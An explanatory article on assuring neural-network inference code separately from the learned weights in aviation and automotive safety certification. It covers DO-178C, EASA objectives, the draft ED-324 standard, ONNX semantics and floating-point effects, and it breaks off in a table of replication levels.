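# Assuring neural network inference code separately from the learned function

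## What inference code is and what a learned function is

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable constants, called weights. A training algorithm sets the weights from example data, whereas a programmer would choose the constants in an ordinary program. An aircraft, car or medical device that uses a neural network contains two things that engineers can examine separately. The inference code is the program, including its libraries and compiled form, that takes an input, carries out the network's arithmetic and returns an output. The learned function is the mapping from inputs to outputs that the network's architecture and weights determine. Safety-critical industries have decades of experience assuring programs, which means gathering evidence that a program does what its specification requires, but far less experience assuring functions learned from data.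 Many engineers therefore propose using established software methods for the code and new kinds of evidence for the function.

### One neuron, two sets of weights

A single neuron is enough to show the division. It multiplies each input by a weight, adds the products to a constant (the bias) and passes the sum through an activation function. A common choice, ReLU or rectified linear unit, keeps positive sums and replaces negative ones with zero. In C:

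```c
float neuron(const float x[2], const float w[2], float b)
{
    float s = b;
    for (int i = 0; i < 2; i++)
        s = s + w[i] * x[i];
    return (s > 0.0f) ? s : 0.0f;
}
```

Suppose x[0] is the speed, in metres per second, at which a car is closing on an obstacle, x[1] is the gap in metres, and the car brakes whenever the function returns a value above zero. At a closing speed of 20 and a gap of 30, the car is 1.5 seconds from impact. With weights of 0.5 and −0.25 and a bias of zero, the sum is 10 − 7.5 = 2.5, so the car brakes. If the first weight is 0.25 instead, the sum is 5 − 7.5 = −2.5, which ReLU turns into zero, so the car does not brake. At that speed, it will brake only once the gap is under 20 metres, which is too late for most cars to stop.

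The program is identical in the two cars. A tester can check it with two calls. The first uses inputs of 1 and 1 with weights of 1 and 1, and should return 2. The second uses the same inputs with weights of −1 and −1, and should return 0. Together, the calls run every line and produce both outcomes of the code's two decisions, the loop condition and the comparison with zero. The tests rightly pass for both cars, because the program multiplies, adds and clips correctly in each. A reviewer with the source file, the test log and the coverage report could not tell which car is safe for someone standing in front of it.

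### Training, inference and frozen weights

Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel (2022), in *Toward Certification of Machine-Learning Systems for Low Criticality Airborne Applications*, distinguish a learning phase, in which an algorithm adjusts the weights on training data, from an inference phase, in which the trained network receives inputs from a camera or other sensor and returns estimates. The division between code and function depends on frozen weights, which stay fixed after training. If the weights kept changing in service, the learned function in use would no longer be the one engineers tested, and the training algorithm would be part of the product. Dmitriev and colleagues exclude such systems. An industry project whose members included Airbus, Boeing, NASA and the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) also excluded them, concluding in AVSI's *Final Report AFE 87* (2020) that the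 first uses of machine learning in commercial aviation would be limited to systems that do not learn after entering service.

Freezing the weights fixes the learned function, but the function may still lack a specification. Goodloe, in *Assuring Safety-Critical Machine Learning Enabled Systems*, contrasts conventional development, in which engineers refine requirements into a precise specification and then into program logic, with machine learning, where "the data is the algorithm". Many gigabytes of bird photographs do not specify what a hummingbird is. But Goodloe also notes that engineers do know how to specify some networks that replace conventional programs, such as those for fuel management or collision avoidance. The braking neuron can also be specified, as "brake when less than two seconds remain". With the first set of weights, its sum is positive exactly when the gap divided by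 the closing speed is under two seconds, and with the second set, exactly when it is under one. A tester with the specification could therefore catch the bad weights with one well-chosen test. That test would be evidence about the learned function, while the inference code would pass its own tests with either set of weights.

### What aviation requires of a program

Civil aviation is unusually explicit about what software assurance requires. Its main document, DO-178C, which the US standards body RTCA and its European counterpart EUROCAE completed in 2011, consists largely of objectives that a developer must meet. How many apply depends on the development assurance level (DAL), which a separate safety assessment assigns according to the worst effect a software failure could have on the aircraft.

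| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Objectives | Main additions to the level below |
|---|---|---|---|
| E | No safety effect | 0 | None |
| D | Minor | 26 | Plans, configuration management, quality assurance; software architecture; high-level requirements and tests of the compiled program against them |
| C | Major | 62 | Low-level requirements, coding standards, checks on the architecture and the source code, statement coverage |
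| B | Hazardous | 69 | Decision coverage; more checks by someone other than the author |
| A | Catastrophic | 71 | Modified condition/decision coverage; further independent checks |

*Explicate ’78* (Holloway and Graydon, 2018), a NASA study for the FAA, reconstructs the argument that these objectives imply. From level D up, the developer writes high-level requirements, shows that they agree with the requirements of the larger system, and tests the compiled program against them with normal and abnormal inputs. From level C up, the developer also writes low-level requirements, detailed enough for a programmer to turn directly into source code, and shows that the code complies with them. Traceability is the record that links each requirement to its code and tests, and each piece of code back to the reason it exists.

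According to Goodloe, coding standards typically forbid recursion and allocating memory while the program runs, because both make it hard to bound the resources a program will consume. Time is one of those resources, and *Software Evidence in the Aviation Domain* (Holloway, 2015) lists timing requirements among the data that DO-178C calls for. To show that code meets them, developers work out a worst-case execution time (WCET), an upper bound on how long a piece of code can take on given hardware. They also work out an upper bound on memory use.

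Under DO-178C, testers derive tests from the requirements, and structural coverage measures which statements, branches or conditions those tests exercise. This is narrower than measuring how thoroughly the software has been tested. Coverage matters because, as Dmitriev and colleagues explain, code that no requirements-based test reaches may do something unintended or may indicate a gap in the requirements or the tests. The strictest measure, modified condition/decision coverage, requires tests to drive every decision, and every condition within a decision, to each possible outcome, and to show that each condition can change the decision by itself. The two calls to the braking neuron already achieve this because each decision there has a single condition.

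All of this is evidence of correctness. Holloway and Graydon say that correctness implies safety only because a separate process has already produced requirements that include everything needed for safety. A developer who follows DO-178C faithfully may well implement bad requirements correctly.

### What survives for the code and fails for the weights

Nearly every item on that list still applies to the C function above. The low-level requirement is a formula, max(0, b + w₀x₀ + w₁x₁), and every line of code traces to some part of it. A reviewer can check the source against a coding standard. The loop runs twice whatever the weights are, and the developer knows in advance how much memory it needs, so the resource analysis is, if anything, simpler than for control software that takes different paths on different inputs. A million weights would require longer loops and bigger arrays, but the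 same kind of analysis. Configuration management and quality assurance also apply. Dmitriev and colleagues find that those objectives are independent of the technology and can be met at any level, with some extra care for very large data sets.

Traceability is the first thing to fail for the weights. An engineer can read a rule off the braking neuron's two weights, but nobody can do that for the networks Goodloe describes, which have thousands of nodes in more than a hundred layers. Training adjusts all the values together, so no single one corresponds to a function of the aircraft. Dmitriev and colleagues conclude that developers cannot meet the traceability objectives for a trained network. In *Next Steps for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), Darren Cofer of the avionics manufacturer Collins Aerospace calls these objectives irrelevant, arguing that neither the weights nor the individual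 lines of code embody design choices that trace to specific requirements.

In the C function, the line that multiplies and adds traces to a requirement about arithmetic. It doesn't trace to "brake in time", and the same line would work equally well in a network that recognises birds. Inference code therefore remains traceable, but only to requirements about how the network computes, which are much less interesting than requirements about what it should do.

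Code coverage, by contrast, is far too easy to achieve. Dmitriev and colleagues quote an earlier experiment in which "a single randomly picked test input was able to achieve 100% code coverage". In a layer of many neurons, one input will usually push some sums above zero and others below, so a single test exercises both outcomes of the ReLU comparison, and the rest of the program is loops that always run. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, add that every input exercises every neuron to some degree. If someone added a line to a hand-written brake controller to make it return zero when the gap is exactly 30 metres, ordinary tests would probably miss that branch, but the coverage report would show it as unexecuted. In a network, the same misbehaviour would be in weights that every test uses, so code coverage would not reveal it.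 Measuring coverage over neurons, by choosing test inputs until each neuron has activated, does not help much; Goodloe judges this easy to achieve and not very meaningful.

Coverage doesn't check constants in conventional software either. A hand-written controller with 0.25 where 0.5 belonged would also reach full coverage. But in conventional software, a requirement that fixes the constant's value and a test near the threshold can catch the error, and these checks are lost with learned weights. Dmitriev and colleagues considered treating weights as a parameter data item, the DO-178C category for constants stored outside the program. They rejected this because the developer would have to verify all of the program's behaviour that results from the item's contents, which is practical for a small configuration table but, in their judgement, impossible for a large network.

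They propose giving the trained network to the software team as a set of low-level requirements, so that the programmers have something exact to implement. The difficulty returns at level C, where somebody must verify that the low-level requirements are accurate, consistent and traceable, which human reviewers cannot do for a mass of weights. Dmitriev and colleagues show that a network can meet every applicable objective at level D, where the objectives for low-level requirements do not apply. The result is useful for functions whose failure has minor effects, but it depends on software at level D being treated as what Cofer calls a black box, which developers test from outside with little attention to how it works.

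### Rounding, and the order of addition

Unlike the numbers in the braking example, most weights cannot be stored exactly by a computer. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, distinguish the theoretical network, a function on real numbers, from the network in use, which almost always runs in floating-point arithmetic. A floating-point number consists of a sign, a fixed number of significant binary digits and a power of two. Single precision, the 32-bit format that *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) gives as the typical default of the main machine-learning libraries, has 24 significant digits, 23 of them stored and the leading 1 implied. After each operation, the processor rounds the result to fit the format.

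In single precision, the result of 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ depends on the order of the operations. Working from the left, the first sum is 16,777,217, which needs 25 binary digits, one more than single precision holds. Under the usual rounding rule the processor returns 16,777,216, and the subtraction then leaves 0. If the subtraction is done first, the answer is 1. Szász and colleagues use this sum to show the effect of precision, since double precision gives 1 even in the original order, and they use a similar sum built on 2⁵³ to show the effect of order. If a neuron had these three numbers as its products, the car would brake under one order of addition and not under the other, even though the weights were the same and the program was defensible both times. This is an extreme case, since it would be strange for a network's sums to mix such different magnitudes, but a compiler or a parallel processor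 can change the order of addition without anyone changing the formula.

Quantization widens the possible difference because it replaces a network's floating-point numbers with lower-precision ones, usually integers with a scale factor. Engineers therefore distinguish the trained model, which passed its tests in the training software, from the deployed model, which runs on the target hardware. *Implementation of airborne ML models with semantics preservation* (Valot, Fabre and colleagues, 2025) describes how a draft aviation standard for machine learning puts a phase of ordinary software development between the two, on condition that the deployed model keeps the properties that engineers verified on the trained one. Bezzecchi and colleagues note that developers cannot check this on the individual software item and have to assess it after integration.

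### The separation thesis

Cofer has drawn the development life cycle of an airborne neural network with a gap in the middle, at the trained model, and the words "mostly unchanged" on either side. The strongest version of that picture is the separation thesis, which holds that inference code is ordinary software once the weights are frozen. On this view, a developer can assure the code to any level, including Level A, with existing methods and without knowing what the network is for. The thesis also holds that everything that makes machine learning hard to assure lies in the learned function, and that evidence gathered on the trained model applies to the product as long as the code reproduces that model.

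Judging by the C function, the part of the thesis about existing methods looks sound. It also has a precedent. Holloway and Graydon show that DO-178C already separates the correctness of software from the adequacy of its requirements, and the thesis replaces those requirements with the learned function. However, bad conventional requirements get caught because a safety engineer can read and dispute them, which nobody can do with an array of weights. The part about carrying evidence over from the trained model is weaker still, because rounding alone can make the implemented model differ from the trained one.

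DO-178C offers little help in judging how much of a safety claim the implementation half can support. Holloway complains that current practice leaves the reasons behind its evidence mostly implicit, which makes it hard to know the relative importance of different kinds of evidence. Holloway and Graydon report that the committee behind the standard broadly agreed that nearly all the objectives were necessary, but agreed much less about why. So nobody can look up how much of the confidence in a conventional program comes from traceability and coverage, or how much remains when both apply only to the arithmetic. In the example of the two cars, Level A evidence for the C function makes it very unlikely that a car with good weights will fail to brake because the program computed the sum incorrectly, but it does not help the car with 0.25. The value of such evidence in a real product depends on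 how often deployed networks fail because of incorrect computation and how often because of bad weights.

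## What standards and regulators allow to be treated as ordinary software

Aviation authorities have had to take a position on the separation thesis before enough networks have flown to supply failure statistics. The two most important sets of documents are the guidance of the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) and a draft standard, numbered ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States. A joint committee of EUROCAE and SAE International, a standards body for the aerospace and car industries, has been preparing the draft since 2019. Both the guidance and the draft let programmers write inference code under the existing DO-178C, but they don't let developers assume that evidence about the trained model carries over to the product. Neither currently allows a network in a function that needs Level A or B.

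The standard has missed the June 2026 publication target that the committee gave the FAA in August 2025, in SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025). An SAE ballot in spring 2025 had drawn about 1,800 comments, and a public consultation had just opened in Europe. In October 2026 EUROCAE's *WG-114* page still listed ED-324 as a draft, with a new target of 31 December 2026, and mid-2027 for its supporting information and use cases. The committee's account to the FAA is based on the seventh draft, so details may still change.

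### The W-shaped life cycle

Engineers usually draw conventional development as a V. The left arm goes down from requirements through design to code, and the right arm goes back up through tests against each of those levels. For machine learning, both EASA and the committee use a W. The W came out of an earlier joint project between EASA and Daedalean, a Swiss company that develops vision systems for aircraft, according to their report *CoDANN II* (2021).

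If the braking neuron were part of an aircraft's taxiing system, the work would run roughly as follows. Safety engineers start with a conventional hazard assessment, which gives them an assurance level and requirements such as "brake when less than two seconds remain". They define the speeds, gaps and weather in which the neuron has to work. A data team collects recorded approaches to obstacles and divides them into separate sets for training, validation and testing. An algorithm finds the weights, and the team then runs the trained model on the test set. The neuron with 0.25 as its first weight should fail this test, because the test set ought to include some approaches with one to two seconds left. This is the learning V, which ends with a model description, an unambiguous specification of the trained model.

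The implementation V starts from that description. Programmers write the C function under DO-178C, or engineers build an equivalent circuit under DO-254, the corresponding standard for electronic hardware. The team then integrates the result with the rest of the system and tests it against successively higher-level requirements, up to those for the aircraft. Bezzecchi and colleagues, two of whom work for helicopter manufacturers, report that the draft leaves DO-178C and DO-254 unchanged.

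The diagram so far matches the separation thesis, with bad weights caught in one V and bad code in the other. EASA's version separates the two less cleanly. The second issue of its *Concept Paper*, published in March 2024, has a dotted line across the W, with traditional processes above it and processes adapted to learning from data below. A note says the line is not meant to divide system from software. EASA also puts model implementation in its chapter on learning assurance, the planned activities meant to show that errors in a data-driven development process were found and corrected. Ordinary software development appears there as one step among several.

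### What the constituent ties together

Both documents insert a new unit between the system and its individual pieces of software and hardware, which aviation engineers call items. The committee calls this unit a machine learning constituent. It consists of one or more models and the data processing they need to run, and the committee treats it "as a single entity for assurance purposes". A constituent can contain several items or be part of one.

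The braking neuron shows why the data processing belongs inside the constituent. Suppose the code that prepares the sensor readings supplies the closing speed in kilometres per hour, while the training data used metres per second. At 20 metres per second, the neuron receives 72 and brakes once the gap is under 144 metres, which is 7.2 seconds from impact. The weights passed their tests, the C function adds and multiplies correctly, and the conversion code may well meet its own specification, but the conversion code and the weights use different units. A developer who assured code and weights as two separate deliverables could miss this error, whereas requirements-based tests of the whole constituent should catch it.

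This choice of unit also determines the highest assurance level allowed. The committee limits the standard's first issue to functions at DAL C or below, and to supervised learning, in which every training example is labelled with the correct answer. Training must happen offline, so the weights are frozen before the product enters service. If the hazard assessment requires a higher level, a developer cannot use the standard. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the working group, which includes the authorities, has not agreed on any initial guidance for Levels A and B.

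EASA sets the same limit for aircraft, but a stricter one for the ground systems that manage air traffic. On the separate scales used for those systems, the draft standard would allow software assurance level 2 and assurance level 3, but EASA rules out both. For unsupervised learning, where the training data have no labels, EASA allows at most Level D, partly because methods for bounding such a model's performance on new data are even less mature.

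Designers of conventional systems can often develop an item to a lower assurance level than the function it serves, provided an independent item would catch its failure. EASA does not allow this inside a constituent, so every item takes the constituent's full level.

A developer may be able to assure an inference function written in C to Level A, but under these documents nobody can use that result to gain approval for a Level A function, because the weights limit the whole constituent to Level C. Level C is still a bigger step than it sounds, because the existing objectives stop working for a trained network at that level, as Dmitriev and colleagues found. The committee proposes that learning assurance can fill that gap.

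### Twelve objectives for implementation

The *Concept Paper* lists twelve objectives for turning a trained model into a deployed one. EASA calls the deployed model the inference model.

| Objective | What the applicant has to do | What the evidence is mainly about |
|---|---|---|
| IMP-01 | Capture the implementation requirements, including WCET, memory and the tolerated difference between trained and deployed outputs | Code; agreement with the trained model |
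| IMP-02 | Validate those requirements and the model description | The hand-over from training |
| IMP-03 | Pass requirements that arise during implementation to the system and safety teams | The link to system safety |
| IMP-04 | Identify every conversion or optimisation made after training and validate its effect | Agreement with the trained model |
| IMP-05 | Develop the software or hardware under suitable development assurance | Code |
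| IMP-06 | Verify that no transformation has harmed the model's defined properties | Agreement with the trained model |
| IMP-07 | Assess differences between the training platform and the platform used for verification | Agreement with the trained model |
| IMP-08 | Measure performance on the test data set | The learned function as deployed |
| IMP-09 | Check stability when inputs fluctuate, for example through sensor noise | The learned function as deployed |
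| IMP-10 | Check robustness in adverse conditions, such as fog | The learned function as deployed |
| IMP-11 | Test against requirements inside the constituent, on the target hardware and with representative interfaces | The whole constituent |
| IMP-12 | Confirm that verification of the constituent is complete | The whole constituent |

The right-hand column is an interpretation, and some rows could be classified differently. On any reading, though, IMP-05 is the only objective that just refers developers to existing software and hardware guidance. EASA expects its usual guidance on airborne software to suffice there, perhaps with additions for problems such as memory management. Existing hardware rules cover programmable and custom chips, but EASA says graphics processors and other AI accelerators will need their own guidance because their parts can interfere with one another in very complex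 ways and their timing may not be deterministic. The same code may therefore qualify as ordinary software on a simple processor but not on a graphics processor.

The code must satisfy IMP-06 as well as IMP-05. IMP-06 counts writing the deployed model as one of the transformations that might alter the model's properties. A team that has met every applicable DO-178C objective therefore still has to show that its program agrees closely enough with the trained model, which is called semantics preservation. EASA wants the applicant to write down beforehand which properties must be preserved and what tolerance applies.

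The tolerance matters because EASA assigns a change to the learning V or the implementation V according to its effect. Quantization and pruning, which removes parts of a network, are its examples of optimisations that may affect behaviour, so they go back to the learning V, where the team has to assess the altered model. Choosing fixed-point arithmetic, or a faster algorithm for the same sums, can stay in the implementation V as long as any change in behaviour is within the tolerance. Replacing floating-point weights with integers could arguably count as either quantization or a choice of arithmetic. The boundary between code and learned function therefore depends partly on measurement, and a team may not know which side a change falls on until it has compared the outputs.

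Under IMP-08, IMP-09 and IMP-10, the applicant repeats on the deployed model the checks of performance, stability and robustness already made on the trained one. EASA evidently does not want to rely on agreement between the two models to show that every result still holds. However, an applicant who verifies all the model's properties on the target platform can skip the analysis of platform differences in IMP-07.

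### A number for the network, none for the program

Another objective, SA-01, is a safety assessment that covers whatever is specific to machine learning. In a conventional assessment, EASA explains, engineers consider random failure only in hardware and do not quantify software reliability. They rely on development to the appropriate assurance level to make errors sufficiently unlikely. For a constituent, however, EASA wants performance metrics from which engineers can estimate an empirical probability for each relevant failure mode.

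Suppose the deployed neuron fails to brake in 3 of 10,000 representative test approaches, and that rate goes into the safety assessment. The C function adds no failure rate of its own, and meeting more DO-178C objectives for it would not lower the measured one. Implementation evidence is still useful because it supports the assumption that the network will behave in the aircraft as it did in the test, but the failure rate has to come from other evidence.

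### Whether a deployed model is just software

In its presentation to the FAA, the committee made one of the strongest cases for treating a deployed model as ordinary software. It said that once deployed, a model is software, and is either correct and qualified or incorrect and not qualified. A qualified model may still have open problem reports, which are records of known defects. This view is appealing because certification engineers know how to handle software, and a deployed network with frozen weights is as fixed as any other program.

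It is unclear what "correct" refers to. If it means agreement with the model description, the neuron with a first weight of 0.25 is correct even though it brakes too late. If it means always braking when less than two seconds remain, a network that fails 3 times in 10,000 is incorrect, and hardly any network that interprets camera images could be correct. On the same slide, SAE International and EUROCAE describe safety in machine learning as "synonymous with performance at thresholds and error acceptance", so a correct model is presumably one that errs no more often than its requirements permit. That definition is reasonable, but it makes correctness a statistical property of the deployed model, which is very different from what an engineer shows by tracing each line of code to a requirement.

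Another problem is that DO-178C works item by item, and according to Bezzecchi and colleagues, nobody can verify agreement with the trained model at that level. Under the draft, developers should therefore make sure that the model's performance will survive implementation before they hand it to the item-level processes. If one item prepares the data, another runs the network and a third interprets the result, each can satisfy its own requirements while small differences build up across all three. The item-level standards can stay unchanged largely because the committee has put the hardest question, whether the implementation agrees with the trained model, outside them.

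The FAA's objection is broader. Its 2024 roadmap favours existing methods unless they are clearly insufficient, separates "learned" AI from AI that keeps learning in service, and starts with uncritical uses. A Level D function from Collins Aerospace that suggests cruising altitudes served as an early trial. None of that conflicts with writing inference code under DO-178C. But Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the FAA is concerned about the draft's emphasis on development processes rather than evaluation of the deployed artifact. In meetings with industry it has described six characteristics on which it expects applicants to base requirements:

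- precision, or how closely outputs match the expected ones in the data
- behaviour, both inside and outside the intended operating conditions
- expected error in use
- the level of statistical confidence in the output
- sensitivity to changes in the input
- completeness of the data over the valid range of inputs

Applicants then have to show how the deployed system meets those requirements.

The authority making this complaint accepts DO-178C, which also consists largely of development activities. A likely explanation is that under DO-178C each requirement leads to readable code that a reviewer can inspect, while the activities in the learning V produce an array of weights. If nobody can read the product, the obvious alternative is to measure it.

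A test on the deployed system catches a wrong answer whether the cause is a bad weight, a unit mix-up or a programming error, so nobody needs to know beforehand whether the fault is in the code or the learned function. The separation thesis tends to obscure this advantage. But testing is poor at finding rare errors, such as a stray branch for a gap of exactly 30 metres, which a coverage report would reveal. An evaluator also cannot judge from the artifact whether the data is complete without knowing how the team collected it. The FAA's approach and the committee's therefore catch different mistakes, and EASA already asks for a fair amount of what the FAA wants in IMP-08 to IMP-11.

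### What changed in 2025 and 2026

EASA's *Concept Paper* was guidance for early applicants and did not claim to be definitive. On 10 November 2025, the agency moved towards binding rules with Notice of Proposed Amendment 2025-07, which it describes as detailed specifications on AI trustworthiness, written in response to the European Union's AI Act. Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* calls the proposed requirements technology-independent and contrasts them with an adaptation of existing regulations. The notice covers systems that assist people or work with them under supervision. Aviación al Día's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025) reported that a second proposal, planned for 2026, would apply the general framework to particular areas of aviation. In September 2026, *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) described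 the agency as still moving towards those domain-specific requirements.

EASA had worried that ED-324 might come too late to support its rulemaking, and it published its proposal while the standard was still in draft. Until ED-324 is published, applicants have proposed requirements but no finished industry standard that shows how they might meet them.

In June 2026 EASA also released a proposed third issue of the *Concept Paper* for consultation. The new issue adds reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards, and symbolic AI, which works with explicit rules and knowledge (EASA, 2026). It also covers advanced automation, where the human user may be remote or absent. Adding reinforcement learning probably changes little for inference code, since a network trained this way can run on the same multiply-and-add loop once its weights are frozen. It matters more for the learned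 function, because there may be no labelled answers to test that function against.

EASA has not publicly moved towards the separation thesis in the meantime. In a September 2026 paper for a conference of Asia-Pacific aviation authorities, EASA (2026) wrote that a model's behaviour "cannot be separated from the data and learning process used to develop it". On this view, a software team can still assure the program separately, but it cannot accept the weights on delivery and judge them without knowing where they came from.

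### Cars and industrial equipment

Car makers met the same problem earlier. Part 6 of ISO 26262, the functional safety standard for road vehicles, covers software development. In *An Analysis of ISO 26262* (2017), Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki found that some of its methods still applied to machine learning and others could be adapted, but many assumed a program written as a sequence of instructions. In 2018 Salay and Czarnecki assessed each software process requirement in part 6. Both studies concern the 2011 edition and are now mainly of historical interest, but the pattern is the same as in aviation. Rules against recursion, rules on initialising variables and measures of statement or branch coverage suit the C function but don't help assure its weights. The clauses that expect a complete specification don't work for the weights either, because a training set is only a sample of the situations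 a car will meet.

ISO/PAS 8800, which ISO published in 2024 for AI in road vehicles, builds on ISO 26262. It covers the systematic errors and random hardware errors that ISO 26262 already addresses, and adds "output insufficiencies", where an AI element gives an inadequate answer. A mistake in the C loop is a systematic error, so the methods in part 6 of ISO 26262 remain relevant. The late-braking neuron is a case of output insufficiency, for which developers need evidence about data and performance.

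The technical report ISO/IEC TR 5469 (2024), written for functional safety in general, sorts AI technology into three classes. Developers can apply existing safety standards to Class I. Those standards are not enough for Class II, but developers can identify other methods that would achieve the properties they need. For Class III, they cannot identify such methods. Inference code fits easily in Class I, while the weights of a large network belong in Class II at best. A technical report imposes no requirements, but ISO and IEC have been developing a successor, TS 22440, that would.

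### Acceptance is not a failure rate

The agreement across these sectors is good evidence about what an assessor will accept, so a developer who proposes DO-178C for the inference code of a Level C constituent should need little justification for that choice. The agreement is much weaker evidence about safety. The drafters reasoned from experience with conventional software, and nobody derived the line between Levels B and C from measured failures of networks on either side of it. EASA attributes its limit on assurance levels to a lack of operational experience and of accepted methods for the hardest objectives.

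The same caution applies to individual objectives. Developers rely on IMP-06 for nearly every property they want to carry over from the trained model, but EASA does not specify which properties must be preserved or how large the tolerance may be. Two applicants could both meet the objective with very different amounts of evidence.

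## How to show that the deployed model computes the same function

What a trained model computes depends partly on the version of its training framework, such as Keras or PyTorch, and on the framework's libraries and the computer it runs on. "Do what Keras does" is therefore not a requirement that a programmer can implement or a reviewer can check under DO-178C. Programmers work instead from the model description written at the end of the learning V. Valot and colleagues, who work at Airbus Helicopters and the French aerospace laboratory ONERA, define this description as a permanent record of the model that has an exact meaning and leaves out anything specific to training, such as a learning rate. It must give the weights, the function that each operator (an elementary step, such as a matrix multiplication or a ReLU) computes, and the rules for combining operators. For the braking neuron,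 the formula max(0, b + w₀x₀ + w₁x₁) and the values of b, w₀ and w₁ would nearly be enough.

Larger networks contain operators whose names don't fully specify what they compute. Gauffriau, De Albuquerque Silva and Pagetti (2023), in *Formal description of ML models for unambiguous implementation*, give the example of max pooling, which slides a window over an array and keeps the largest value at each position. If the windows don't fit the array evenly, the framework can pad the edges. Keras adds padding only on the right and at the bottom, whereas PyTorch adds it equally on opposite sides. For example, a window two places wide might move two places at a time along a row of three values, 1, 5 and 2. In Keras, the first window holds 1 and 5 and the second holds 2 and the padding, so the result is 5, 2. In PyTorch, with one element of padding at each end, the first window holds the padding and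 1 and the second holds 5 and 2, so the result is 1, 5. A description that specified only "max pooling with padding" would allow either result. *TorchLean* (2026), which treats the network's definition as the reference for both running and verifying it, attributes many deep learning failures to ordinary mismatches, including differences in padding conventions.

A developer could avoid relying on a description by repeating every test of the trained model on the target hardware and correcting the implementation whenever a property fails. Another option is to reverse-engineer the training framework and reproduce its arithmetic exactly, but Valot and colleagues call this highly costly, and it works for only one version of a framework that changes regularly. They propose a middle course, in which engineers work out how far the deployed model's outputs may differ from the trained model's without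 breaking a requirement, then check that the difference stays below that limit. Valot and colleagues read the draft standard as exempting developers who do this from a second round of verification, although EASA's objectives still require much of it.

### What ONNX leaves open

A trained model can have millions of weights, too many to copy by hand, so engineers export it to an exchange format. One of the most widely supported is ONNX, the Open Neural Network Exchange, which had 193 operators according to *The CAISAR Platform* (2025). The ONNX specification is deliberately written not to imply any method of implementation. A model lists each operator after those whose results it uses, but a runtime, the program that executes the model, may run the operators in any order that respects these dependencies. It may also substitute its own optimised versions of some operators. This freedom suits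 a format meant to let one model run on many kinds of machine, but it complicates assurance because two runtimes can both conform to ONNX and return different outputs.

The specification allows a model to list a weight as both a constant and an input. A runtime may then let the caller override the constant, so the weights of a network exported this way are not guaranteed to stay fixed.

Valot and colleagues complain that ONNX's operator definitions sometimes lack critical details. They also complain that the format records which number type each array uses but does not define what an operation should return when the result is outside that type's range. The second complaint is slightly too sweeping, because ONNX does have rules for some conversions between number types. Its *Cast* operator turns the 16-bit integer 200 into −56 as an 8-bit integer, because it drops the higher bits, and it turns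 a floating-point number too large for a smaller floating-point format into infinity. But when a floating-point number is too large for an integer type, the result is "undefined".

Suppose the braking car's software converts the gap from floating point to an 8-bit integer, which can hold values from −128 to 127. At a closing speed of 20 and a gap of 200 metres, the car has ten seconds to spare. A runtime that returns the nearest available value, 127, produces a sum of 10 − 31.75 = −21.75, and the car correctly does not brake. A runtime that drops the higher bits returns −56, which produces a sum of 10 + 14 = 24, and the car brakes unnecessarily. ONNX permits both conversions. The PyTorch forum post *Tensor.to() specification for out-of-range value* describes a similar difference in practice, where converting −2 to an unsigned 8-bit integer gave 254 in PyTorch on every platform the user tried,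 but different answers in the numerical library NumPy.

An operator's meaning can also depend on its version. By default, version 23 of ONNX's conversion operator turns infinity into "not a number" in two of four 8-bit floating-point formats, while version 24 turns it into the largest finite number in all four. ONNX requires each model to name the versions it uses, so a developer can at least remove this ambiguity.

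### NNEF and SONNX

Gauffriau and colleagues compared several exchange formats and preferred the Neural Network Exchange Format (NNEF), from the industry consortium Khronos. An NNEF model is a readable text file with separate weight files. Each line of the text is one instruction with every parameter written out, including the padding at each border, so a reviewer can trace generated code back to the description. But NNEF did not specify the execution order of the instructions when more than one was possible.

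Gauffriau and colleagues filled this gap with Petri nets, a notation in which tokens mark the values that are ready. An instruction can run once all its inputs have tokens, and it then produces a token for its result. Gauffriau and colleagues also use the notation to show formally that a network still behaves like the original when engineers split it across a chip, with one part as a software item under DO-178C and another as a circuit under DO-254. Their proposal covers only feed-forward networks, in which no layer's output loops back into an earlier layer.

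They also took the draft standard to mean that the target should reproduce the trained model exactly. Valot, Pagetti and colleagues later chose ONNX for its wide support and replaced exact reproduction with a tolerance. ONNX therefore needs the precise definition that had made NNEF attractive. The SONNX (Safe ONNX) working group is trying to supply it by writing a safety profile, a more restricted and more precisely defined version of ONNX. Its members include Airbus, Thales, ONERA and the University of Minho, according to Critical Software's *Dependable AI*. Eric Jenn of the French research institute IRT Saint Exupéry presented the group's initial results at a 2026 conference. The abstract, DATE's *W03.3 SONNX*, gives the aim as serving safety-critical industries without diverging from the ONNX standard.

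The group's formal operator specifications from 2026 are an example. In *Verified Tensor Operators for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, the code that accompanies one of two papers, each operator has an informal specification in words, formulas and examples, which also lists the restrictions that ONNX and the safety profile place on its inputs. From this, the developers derive a formal specification in Why3, a platform for proving programs correct. The formal specification has an abstract level, which gives only the mathematics, and a concrete level, which is a step-by-step program on arrays laid out as in C. The developers prove that the program implements the mathematics, and Why3 then extracts C code from this program.

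The other paper covers the graph that connects the operators. Its abstract level leaves the order of execution open, and its concrete level is an implementation that the group proved deterministic and correct. Critical Software proposes using the verified code as an oracle, a trusted source of answers for testing faster implementations.

This work covers only a subset of the operators so far, and the one complete network in the repository is a logistic regression, which is a single neuron. *Formal Safety Verification of ONNX Operators*, a student project by Sá, Liquito and Caixeiro, covers LeNet-5, a small network from 1998 that reads handwritten digits, and proves all 325 verification goals. The proof rules out memory access outside an array's bounds and shows that array sizes match from layer to layer. But it represents each operator in the chain by a contract without an implementation,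 and the students left the arithmetic of convolutions and the effects of rounding for future work. The proof therefore doesn't rule out a convolution that returns wrong numbers in an array of the right size.

### Four levels of replication

A programmer implementing a complete formula must still choose number formats and the order of operations. Valot and colleagues sort these decisions into four levels, SL0 to SL3, each adding detail to the one before.

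| Level | What the description fixes | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| SL0: mathematical notation | Each operator as a function on real numbers or integers | Little to write, but the trained model needs enough margin to absorb all the effects of rounding |
| SL1: machine numbers | The number format, and the result when a value does not fit it | Overflow rules for every operation; the IEEE 754 standard supplies them for floating point |
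| SL2: ordered operations | The order of every addition and multiplication, and the approximations for functions such as exp | A specification down to single operations, with less freedom to reorder them for speed |
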